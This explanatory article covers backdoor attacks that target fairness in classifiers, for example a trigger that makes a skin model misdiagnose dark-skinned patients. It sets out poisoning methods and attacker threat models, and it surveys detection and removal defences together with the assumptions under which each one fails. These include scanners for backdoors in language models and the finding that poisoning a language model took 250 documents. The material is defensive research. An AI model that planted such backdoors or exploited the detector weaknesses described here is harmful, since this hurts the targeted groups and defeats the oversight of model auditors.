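# Detecting backdoor attacks on fairness with standard model defences

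## What is a fairness-targeted backdoor?

A fairness-targeted backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training. On ordinary inputs, the model performs as its owner expects and treats demographic groups about as evenly as an untampered model would. When an input carries a secret signal, the model makes errors for one group but still mostly works for everyone else. The targeted group might be patients with dark skin, women, or people whose religion is mentioned in an online comment.

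Fairness-targeted backdoors are a recent combination of two research fields. Security researchers have studied backdoors in neural networks, also called Trojans, since 2017. Fairness researchers ask why models serve some groups worse than others. Luo and Shu (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias* that work on models that combine images and text has treated such gaps as accidents of the data. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) built a fairness-targeted backdoor for image classifiers in *TrojFair*. Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024), who had all worked on *TrojFair*, built one for text classifiers in *BadFair*. Most measurements of how well these attacks work come from the people who designed them.

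### Poisoning and triggers

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Anyone who can alter the examples can therefore alter the model, an attack known as data poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning degrades the model on everything, targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it misclassify inputs that contain a particular pattern.

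This pattern, called the trigger, may be a small patch of pixels in one corner of an image or a rare string such as "cf" in a sentence. The simplest method comes from BadNets, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2017. The attacker adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen target class. The trigger is the only thing these images share that predicts the new label, so the model learns to associate the two.

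Two metrics measure the outcome of a backdoor attack. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that it assigns to the target class. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and also high clean accuracy, because a model that does badly on ordinary inputs will not be deployed, or will not stay deployed.

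### Fairness as an accuracy gap

Group fairness asks whether a model works equally well for different groups of people. The backdoor papers measure it in the plainest way available, as the difference in accuracy between the target group, which the attacker means to harm, and the non-target group, which is everyone else:

$$\text{Bias} = |\text{ACC}(G_t) - \text{ACC}(G_{nt})|$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of samples from the target group and $G_{nt}$ is the set from the non-target group. A backdoored model has two such gaps, both measured in percentage points. Clean bias (CBias in the papers) is the gap on inputs without the trigger, and triggered bias (PBias) is the gap on inputs with it.

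The measure drops the sign, so it does not show which group does worse, and it treats all errors alike. In the skin-disease scenario of Zheng and colleagues, the trigger causes false alarms by making the model report malignant conditions that dark-skinned patients do not have. In the comment-moderation scenario of Xue and colleagues, it causes missed detections by making the model pass toxic comments about Jewish people as harmless. The measure counts both as lost accuracy. Other fairness measures distinguish these errors better. Statistical parity difference compares how often each group receives the positive label, and equal opportunity difference compares how often the model finds the true positives in each group. But ordinary inputs lack the trigger, so an auditor who computes these measures on them still does not see how the model behaves when the trigger is present.

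### Three ways to poison a model

An ordinary backdoor makes a model assign triggered inputs to the target class, whatever group a person belongs to. It greatly reduces accuracy on those inputs but barely affects fairness, in the narrow sense that it affects all groups about equally. Zheng and colleagues poisoned a face classifier in this way on the FairFace dataset. The classifier assigned triggered images of women to the target class 99.92% of the time and those of men 99.67% of the time. The triggered bias was 0.95 points, almost the same as the model's 0.96-point gap before the attack.

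Always-on fairness poisoning needs no trigger, such as a patch or a code word, in the model's inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who can add points to the training set but cannot change any input after deployment. The attacker picks a subpopulation, either by matching recorded features such as age or by clustering similar examples, and adds mislabelled examples from it. The trained model then fails on ordinary members of that subpopulation and performs about as before on the rest. Because the harm shows up on ordinary inputs, checking accuracy group by group can reveal it.

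A group-conditioned trigger changes the output only when the input carries the trigger and belongs to the target group. To train this behaviour, the attacker relabels triggered examples from the target group and mixes in cover samples, which are triggered examples from other groups with their correct labels. Without them, the trigger would work on everyone. Luo and Shu describe how the training objective differs from that of an ordinary backdoor, which has one term that rewards correct answers on clean inputs and one that rewards the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. The fairness-targeted version splits the triggered term by group, rewarding the attacker's answer for the target group and the correct answer for the others.

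The model has no input field for a person's group, so it has to infer the group from skin tone in a photograph or the words of a comment. Earlier fairness attacks on tabular data, by contrast, generally relied on an explicit column for age or gender when the model was in use.

### The attacker's three goals

In Zheng et al. and Xue et al., the attacker tries to maximise the same three quantities. Here $\hat f$ is the backdoored model, $D$ is the whole set of samples, and $x$ and $y$ are an input and its true label. The trigger is $\tau$, the input with the trigger added is $x \oplus \tau$, and the target class is $y^t$. $\Pr_S[\cdot]$ is the share of samples in a set $S$ for which the statement in brackets is true.

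Utility is accuracy on clean inputs:

$$\text{Utility} = \Pr_{D}[\hat f(x)=y]$$

Effectiveness is the attack success rate within the target group:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \Pr_{G_t}[\hat f(x\oplus\tau)=y^t]$$

Discrimination, despite the name, is accuracy for the non-target group when the trigger is present:

$$\text{Discrimination} = \Pr_{G_{nt}}[\hat f(x\oplus\tau)=y]$$

If the attacker achieves all three, the triggered bias is almost necessarily large, because the model assigns the target group to a single class while its predictions for the other groups stay the same.

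The utility formula does not include groups, so it does not require the clean bias to be small. A model that meets all three goals has roughly the gap that the clean training data would have produced without the attack. In practice, "fair on clean inputs" in this literature therefore means about as unfair as the model would have been without the attack. Luo and Shu add the missing condition by requiring an accuracy gap near zero on clean inputs and a large one on triggered inputs.

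### The skin-image case

The clearest example uses Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical photographs covering 114 skin conditions. Annotators who were not dermatologists labelled the images by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 6 (darkest). Most of the images show light skin. *CIRCLe* (2022), a paper on skin-lesion classifiers that ignore skin colour, reports 11,060 images of types 1 to 3 and 4,949 of types 4 to 6. Zheng and colleagues' target group was only the patients above type 4, and their target class was a malignant diagnosis.

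ResNet-18, a fairly small image-recognition network, was trained once on clean data and once on poisoned data. Accuracy on ordinary images was 80.43% before the attack and 79.94% after it. The accuracy gap between the groups, called the clean bias, fell from 4.99 to 4.53 points, so the backdoored model looked very slightly fairer than the clean one by that measure. With the trigger present, the backdoored model classified 93.56% of images of dark-skinned patients as malignant, compared with 12.35% for other patients, and the triggered bias was 57.58 points.

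The same experiment gave similar results on two other datasets and with a second network, ViT-16, which uses the attention mechanism familiar from language models. FairFace contains photographs of faces, with women as the target group, and ISIC contains images of skin lesions, with patients under 20 as the target group. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy | Gap before attack | Clean bias | Attack success, target group | Attack success, non-target group | Triggered bias |
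|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, ResNet-18 | 71.74 | 71.62 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 97.13 | 22.06 | 49.63 |
| FairFace, ViT-16 | 72.56 | 71.46 | 1.06 | 1.28 | 97.55 | 13.48 | 59.23 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, ResNet-18 | 80.43 | 79.94 | 4.99 | 4.53 | 93.56 | 12.35 | 57.58 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, ViT-16 | 78.32 | 78.14 | 4.75 | 6.74 | 92.48 | 14.17 | 54.15 |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 86.79 | 86.37 | 13.13 | 13.73 | 88.90 | 4.28 | 65.70 |
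| ISIC, ViT-16 | 87.29 | 87.01 | 12.92 | 12.54 | 88.77 | 3.55 | 65.74 |

On ordinary inputs, the gap changes most for ViT-16 on Fitzpatrick17k, where it rises by two points, and accuracy falls by at most 1.1 points. On ISIC, the model already had a 13-point gap between age groups before the attack.

The claim that the other patients go unharmed needs qualification, because they probably lose accuracy too, perhaps a couple of points and perhaps much more. Zheng and colleagues report the triggered accuracy gap for Fitzpatrick17k but not the two accuracies behind it, though these can be roughly bounded. If the model classifies 93.56% of the target group's images as malignant, it can be right only about the images that are malignant and some of the remaining 6.44%. Roughly 14% of the dataset's images show malignant conditions. If the share is similar among dark-skinned patients, their triggered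 accuracy cannot exceed about 20%. Adding the reported gap puts accuracy for everyone else between about 58% and 78%, compared with roughly 80% without the trigger.

The 12.35% attack success rate is also hard to interpret on its own, because the formula counts every image in the group, including those whose true diagnosis is the target class. Some of these "successes" are therefore correct answers. How many depends on how broadly the malignant class was defined, which the paper does not specify.

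*Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) found 1,425 pairs of almost identical images in Fitzpatrick17k, and a human reviewer confirmed over 98% of them as duplicates. In 803 of those pairs the two copies had different skin-type labels, and in 199 the labels were more than one step apart. The same photograph can therefore be in the target group under one file name and outside it under another. The original release also had no separate test set, so copies of an image could end up in both the training and test sets that a researcher creates, which would inflate the measured accuracy. The 57-point gap remains despite these problems, but the half-point changes in clean accuracy and clean bias are too small to read much into, especially since Zheng and colleagues report averages over five runs without the spread.

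Luo and Shu provide some outside support for the main effect. They adapted TrojFair to a model that takes both images and text and tested it on another skin-lesion dataset, HAM10000, with women as the target group. On triggered inputs, the model was right for 10.12% of women and 74.42% of men. This 64.30-point gap was larger than the 49.16-point gap from their own competing attack at the same stage, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate TrojFair's effect.

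### Who could do it, and what the defender sees

Zheng et al. and Xue et al. assume an attacker who can tamper with a small part of the training data and knows something about the rest, but does not know the design of the victim's model, cannot see its parameters and cannot control how the victim trains it. The attacker might gain access through social engineering, a security hole, or a public dataset on a sharing platform such as Hugging Face. Xue et al. give the example of a set of two million public comments that companies can download to build moderation filters.

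In the FairFace experiments, poisoning 1% of the training data still produced an attack success rate of 87.55% on women and a triggered bias of 28.75 points, though at that rate the trigger also affected 40.87% of images of men. Work on large language models suggests that the absolute number of poisoned examples can matter more than the percentage. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. That backdoor only made the model useless when triggered. A backdoor that has to distinguish between groups may need more examples, but the experiments did not test one.

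The other likely attacker is the publisher of a downloadable model. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so many take a published one and continue training it on their own data. Luo and Shu consider a publisher who controls the data, architecture and training up to the release, but nothing afterwards. The publisher doesn't know the customer's private data or update schedule, but can guess the field. For example, the publisher of a medical model can expect hospitals to use it. NIST treats this kind of attack as supply-chain poisoning and calls defending against it a critical open problem.

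There are few real cases. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The incidents it documents are the 2016 poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and an attack that got a ransomware family misclassified on the VirusTotal scanning service. All three systems kept learning from data that outsiders sent them, and none of the attacks is reported to have used a hidden trigger, let alone one tied to a demographic group.

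To use a backdoor, someone also has to put the trigger into the input. This is easy with a comment filter, because the person writing the abusive comment can include the trigger words. It is much less obvious how a patch would get into a photograph in a clinic, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain this. If the backdoor is group-conditioned, the attacker does not have to pick out the victims, because a patch added to every photograph, say by a compromised camera or upload tool, would do most of its harm to the target group.

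The defender's resources depend on how the attacker introduced the backdoor. A company that trained on poisoned data still has that data, but the poisoned examples may be mixed in with hundreds of thousands of others. A hospital that downloaded a finished model usually has only the model and a limited supply of its own clean, labelled images. Neither knows the trigger, the target class or the target group, or whether there is a backdoor at all. They may know which attributes are sensitive but lack a reliable record of them for each person, as with the contradictory skin types in Fitzpatrick17k. With clean images and group labels, they can measure clean accuracy and clean bias. In the skin-image case, these were 79.94% and 4.53 points for the backdoored model, against 80.43% and 4.99 points for the honest model.

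## How do standard methods detect a backdoor?

Measuring a model's accuracy and fairness on ordinary inputs reveals almost nothing about a backdoor. Some detection methods instead search the finished model for a small input change that is suspiciously effective at altering its output. Others check the training data for odd examples or test each input as it arrives. The choice depends on what the defender has access to. A hospital that has only a downloaded model, for example, cannot check the training data.

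Researchers designed nearly all of these methods for ordinary backdoors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes that many of the older tools work against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image. They struggle when the trigger changes from image to image, or when the attacker edits the model's parameters directly.

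### Trigger inversion: Neural Cleanse

Making a classifier label images from every other class as "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the images, because the change has to outweigh everything else in the picture. If the model has a backdoor for that class, the trigger alone is enough, and it may cover only 1% of the image. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign clean images to it, then checks whether one class needs a far smaller change than the rest.

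The search needs a general way to write "add a patch". Wang and colleagues use a pattern $\Delta$, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel:

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x'$ is the altered one, $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position, and $c$ is the colour channel. The pixel stays unchanged where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. Real patches use only 0 and 1, but allowing values in between lets the defender improve the mask by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment also used to train the network.

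For a candidate class $y^t$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y^t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

where $f$ is the model and $X$ is a set of clean images. The first term, $\ell$, is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the altered images to $y^t$. The second is the size penalty. $|m|$ is the sum of all the mask values (the L1 norm), so it roughly counts the replaced pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. A large $\lambda$ produces a tiny patch that fools few images, and a small one produces a patch that fools everything but covers half the picture. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in the candidate class. They report that detection does not depend much on the exact level.

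The defender repeats the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class. For a model that recognises the faces of 1,283 people, this took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours when Wang and colleagues stopped most searches early and finished only the promising ones.

### The outlier test, with an example

To decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD). The defender takes the median of the mask sizes, measures how far each size lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. Each class then gets an anomaly index:

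$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $s_k$ is the mask size for class $k$. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Unusually large masks don't matter.

Suppose a model has ten classes and the searches give these invented sizes:

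| Class | Mask size | Distance from median (75) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | 4.64 |
| B | 62 | 13 | 1.10 |
| C | 68 | 7 | 0.59 |
| D | 70 | 5 | 0.42 |
| E | 74 | 1 | 0.08 |
| F | 76 | 1 | 0.08 |
| G | 80 | 5 | 0.42 |
| H | 84 | 9 | 0.76 |
| I | 88 | 13 | 1.10 |
| J | 95 | 20 | 1.69 |

The median distance is 8, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 8, or 11.86. Class A scores 55 / 11.86 = 4.64, far above the threshold, and no other class reaches 2. The defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with target class A, and the recovered patch is an estimate of the trigger.

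In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and all the matching clean models scored below 2. But in two of the backdoored models, the test also flagged classes without a backdoor, including 23 in the 1,283-person model. In the four models poisoned by the BadNets method, the recovered patch was in the same place as the real one but was smaller. In one face model, the recovered patch had a mask size of 171, compared with 576 for the attacker's square. In the other two models, which were poisoned by a different attack, the recovered patch appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different.

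Large triggers weaken the test because the target class then needs a mask about as big as the other classes do. On a traffic-sign model, Neural Cleanse stopped working once the patch grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. Having many backdoors in one model also weakens the test, since small masks are then no longer unusual. In the same model, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors.

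Neural Cleanse therefore assumes that one small, fixed change moves inputs from every other class to the target class, and that most classes have no such shortcut. A source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on inputs from certain classes, violates the first assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest searching each pair of source and target classes separately, which worked on the only pair they tried, two classes of handwritten digits. This search does not directly fit a group-conditioned trigger, because members of a demographic group can appear in every class.

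### Why the test is weak with two to five classes

The outlier test needs enough classes to establish a normal mask size, so it cannot work with only two. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so both lie equally far from it, and the MAD is that same distance. Both classes therefore score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however much their mask sizes differ. A benign-or-malignant classifier with mask sizes of 1 and 1,000 would pass the test.

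With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps on either side of the middle value, so the verdict depends on how close together two classes happen to be. More invented numbers show how this goes wrong:

| Classes | Mask sizes | Backdoor | MAD | Index of smallest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20, 75 | yes | 27.5 | 0.67 | missed |
| 3 | 20, 75, 95 | yes | 20 | 1.85 | missed |
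| 3 | 60, 75, 78 | no | 3 | 3.37 | false alarm |
| 5 | 20, 62, 75, 80, 95 | yes | 13 | 2.85 | found |
| 5 | 20, 50, 75, 95, 110 | yes | 25 | 1.48 | missed |

The false alarm in the third row is unsurprising. If a clean model's three mask sizes were independent draws from one normal distribution, the smallest would score above 2 about 23% of the time. With five classes the test can detect a backdoor, but its estimate of normal variation comes from only four clean classes, and one of them can change the result.

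The method also seems to detect only smaller triggers when there are few classes. Wang and colleagues explain that inputs from different classes are more distinct when there are many classes, so the clean classes need larger masks and a large trigger still stands out. They detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the 1,283-class face model, but only up to 18% in the ten-class handwritten digit model. Classifiers for medical diagnosis or comment moderation often have fewer than ten classes.

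### ABS and triggers that are not patches

Trigger inversion can also recover the wrong pattern. An aeroplane's wing pasted onto any picture pushes a classifier towards "airplane", much as a trigger would. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor for the airplane class with a yellow rectangle as the trigger. Neural Cleanse recovered roughly the rectangle in about 60% of runs and a wing-like shape in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. For triggers covering 6% of the picture, its detection rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing detector, though the wing problem follows from how the search works.

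The ABS detector first tests individual neurons. The defender feeds in a clean image, overrides one neuron's activation with a range of values and records how each class's score changes. ABS flags the neuron if some value greatly raises one class's score whatever the image shows. A normal neuron that responds to a strong feature, such as antlers, can have the same effect, so ABS then runs trigger inversion guided by the flagged neuron. It reports a backdoor only if the resulting pattern consistently moves images of other classes to the class whose score the neuron raised.

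Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models and reported detection rates above 90% in most cases, using a single image per class. Their two main assumptions are that the trigger sends clean inputs from any class to the target class with high probability, and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target class's score. Stimulating groups of neurons would take little extra programming but make the search far larger.

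Some triggers, such as photo filters, have no fixed pattern to recover because they change almost every pixel and change each image differently. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, therefore introduces FeatureRE, a method that searches the network's internal activations as well as pixels. The paper reports that triggered images produce nearly the same values on a small set of neurons, whatever else the images show. FeatureRE looks for an image transformation that reproduces this effect and reports a backdoor if the reconstructed trigger succeeds more than 80% of the time. Because this threshold is fixed, the method does not need to compare classes. It still assumes that the trigger's effect is independent of the rest of the image.

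### Trigger inversion for text

Gradient descent makes small adjustments, but words can't be changed into other words in small steps. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. BERT, a widely used text model, has about 30,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. A defender can search for a trigger among embeddings directly, but the best result usually matches no real word. *PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, gives an example from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection contest organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which the trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that flipped the model's classification of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them.

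PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Multiplying the list by the embedding table gives a weighted average of embeddings, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly. The defender inserts this unknown word into 20 clean sentences from each class and adjusts the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words with the highest probabilities are the suspected triggers.

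PICCOLO tests whether a model reacts unusually sharply to any suspect word, without trying to rebuild the exact trigger, which may be a phrase of unknown length. Liu and colleagues found this sharp reaction in backdoored models but not in clean ones. Because the test does not depend on comparing many classes, it can be used on text classifiers with only two. In tests on 3,839 models, PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of clean and backdoored models and 0.5 means guessing.

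Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), which Shen, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022), also works with weighted averages of tokens. It gradually forces the weights to concentrate on one token, so that the search ends on something an attacker could type. A setting called the temperature controls this concentration. If the search gets stuck on a poor candidate, DBS raises the temperature again, which spreads the weights out and lets the search move elsewhere. The paper tests DBS on more than 1,600 models, roughly half of them backdoored, and reports that it outperformed four other methods.

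DBS assumes that some sequence of tokens flips nearly all of the defender's sample sentences. For PICCOLO, one revealing word from the trigger can be enough, and Liu and colleagues say that it also handles attacks that flip only one class. But both methods optimise over a whole batch of sentences, so the signal is much weaker if the trigger works on only a few of them.

### Filtering the training data

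A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples. In the usual attack, these examples come from another class but are labelled as the target class. The model assigns clean and poisoned examples to the same class for different reasons, and the difference may show in its internal activations.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a model on the suspect data. For each training example $x_i$ they record its representation $\mathcal{R}(x_i)$, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network produces. Within each label, they subtract the average representation $\widehat{\mathcal{R}}$ and use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

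$$\tau_i = \big((\mathcal{R}(x_i)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}})\cdot v\big)^2$$

If the poisoned examples form a distant clump, the clump causes much of the variation, so $v$ points roughly towards it and the poisoned examples get the highest scores. The defender assumes an upper limit on how many examples an attacker could have poisoned, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each label, and retrains the model from scratch.

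Tran and colleagues prove that the separation works if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 10% of a label is poisoned, the averages must lie at least 7.7σ apart. At 1% the distance rises to 24.5σ, because a smaller clump has less influence on $v$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed at shorter distances.

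On CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000 made the model misclassify more than 90% of triggered images. Filtering and retraining brought the error to within 1% of a clean model's. The same calculation on raw pixels failed, so the method depends on the network amplifying the trigger during training. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same steps to models trained on program code.

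The basic procedure ranks examples without testing whether the data is poisoned, so it deletes examples from clean classes too. In the CIFAR-10 case, a defender who allows for 250 poisoned images would remove 375 images from every class.

Activation clustering does try to reach a verdict. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, take the activations of the last hidden layer, separate them by label, compress them to ten dimensions and split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres. The algorithm always returns two clusters, whether or not there is any poison, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of judging them:

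- Relative size. Poisoned examples should form a small cluster, while honest data should split about evenly. In the tests, however, one clean class split 30/70 and one poisoned class split 29/71.
- Silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Most poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more and clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
- Exclusionary reclassification. The defender retrains the model without one cluster and uses it to classify the missing examples. Honest examples mostly get their own label back, whereas poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.

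The third way was the most reliable but required the most computation. Its score is the number of examples in a cluster that keep their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other label. A score below 1 indicates that the cluster is poisoned. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored at least 3.5.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether natural variety within a class would disrupt the clustering. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with other digits, and the method still separated poisoned from honest data almost perfectly. They reason that training required the network to learn differences between classes but not within them. Their tests were small and used handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned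 and honest data do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

Both filters assume that poisoned examples are a minority within the target label and that their activations differ clearly from those of clean examples. Cover samples can blur this difference because the trigger alone no longer determines the label. A customer who received only the finished model can't use either filter.

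### Checking inputs at run time

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each input while the model is in use. It exploits the strength of an ordinary trigger. Blending one photograph with another normally makes a classifier's prediction less certain. But if the first photograph carries a trigger that overrides everything else, the model keeps giving the target class with high confidence, whatever the second photograph shows.

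For each incoming image, STRIP makes $N$ copies and blends each with a different clean image. It then computes the entropy of the model's output for each copy, a measure of uncertainty, and averages the results:

$$H_n=-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\log_2 y_i, \qquad H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_i$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$ for copy $n$. With two classes, a 50/50 output has an entropy of 1 bit and a 99/1 output has about 0.08 bits. An input with a low average entropy is suspicious. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much its answers differ between copies, so a model that confidently gave a different answer for every copy would also score low.

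The defender has no triggered images, so Gao and colleagues set the alarm threshold from clean ones. They assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution and put the threshold at the level below which a small share of them, such as 1%, fall. On CIFAR-10 with a small trigger, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gave a threshold of 0.28. All 2,000 triggered test images fell below it. In the worst case they report at the 1% setting, a small square on handwritten digits, 1.85% of triggered images went undetected.

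STRIP needs only the model's output probabilities, so it suits a defender who cannot inspect the model's internals. With ten copies per input, it added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction on a traffic-sign model. However, it can detect a backdoor only once someone uses the trigger. The entropy cannot exceed 1 bit with two classes, compared with 3.3 bits with ten, so clean and triggered inputs can differ less.

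STRIP relies mainly on the trigger's effect surviving when the input is blended with any other image. Wang, Mei and colleagues note that it fails when the trigger sits near the centre of the image or overlaps the main object. Gao and colleagues found that clean and triggered inputs still had visibly different entropies in one model with a source-specific backdoor, but a defender without triggered examples could not use the difference. They concluded that STRIP and Neural Cleanse both appear ineffective against this kind of attack.

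### Generative language models

Trigger inversion for a classifier runs once per possible output. A chatbot can produce any text, so a defender cannot test every possible target. BAIT, a scanner that Guangyu Shen and colleagues published in 2025, searches for the attacker's target text without recovering the trigger. Backdoor training makes a generative model unusually likely to complete the target text once it is given the beginning, even without the trigger. The defender therefore adds possible first tokens to ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them produces the same continuation across prompts with abnormally high probability.

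In early 2026, Microsoft researchers proposed a different approach in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the defender first prompts the model to reproduce memorised training text. The defender then tests fragments of that text for the unusual attention patterns and output changes that a trigger causes.

BAIT assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce a specific text, and the Microsoft scanner assumes that the model will leak what it memorised. If a backdoor made a chatbot's answers slightly worse for one group, without any fixed wording, BAIT would have no target text to recover.

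## How do standard methods remove a backdoor?

A defender who suspects a backdoor could train a replacement model, given enough money and trusted data. Removal methods instead try to repair the existing model with a small set of clean examples. Most don't require detecting a backdoor first, so a defender can also apply them as a precaution.

### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on new examples, in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned. The defender uses clean, correctly labelled examples and hopes that the link between the trigger and the target class fades. They need access to the model's parameters but don't need to know the trigger, the target class or the target group. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network, in under an hour, whereas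 training it from scratch can take more than six days.

The weakness of training on clean examples is that they don't contain the trigger. In many image networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean example, its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change its weights. A backdoor that relies on these neurons can therefore survive.

### Fine-pruning

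In fine-pruning, the defender runs clean examples through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then deletes neurons one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean examples falls by a set amount. Fine-tuning the remaining network recovers most of the lost accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored networks: a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recogniser triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign recogniser triggered by a sticky note. Pruning had no effect at first, because the least active neurons were used for neither clean inputs nor the backdoor. The attack success rate collapsed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, and accuracy on clean inputs was still close to the original at that point.

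An attacker can easily defeat pruning alone by making the backdoor use the same neurons as the normal task, since deleting dormant neurons then does not remove it. In the face network, pruning disabled such a backdoor only after accuracy had fallen below 23%. Fine-tuning works better because clean examples activate these neurons, so training can change them. The table shows results for both kinds of attack, in percent.

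| Network | Backdoor | Attack success, no defence | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Spoken digits | ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9 | 87.3 |
| Faces | shared neurons | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
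| Spoken digits | shared neurons | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Traffic signs | shared neurons | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 82.0 | 87.4 |

The traffic-sign attacker wanted any wrong answer rather than one particular class, so the traffic-sign row shows the share of accuracy lost when the trigger is present. This goal is easier to achieve, and the backdoor partly survived.

Liu and colleagues tested only one family of image networks. They also give no guarantee against an attacker who prepares the model so that fine-tuning settles on a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. Ranking neurons by average activation could also lead the defender to prune neurons that respond mainly to features of a small group early, because these neurons will have low averages if the defender's clean set contains few members of that group.

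### Unlearning with a recovered trigger

Unlearning gives the model the examples that plain fine-tuning lacks. The defender first needs an estimate of the trigger, $\hat\tau$, for example from Neural Cleanse. The defender then adds this estimate to clean inputs, keeps the correct labels and continues training:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \ell\big(f_\theta(x\oplus\hat\tau),y\big)\Big]$$

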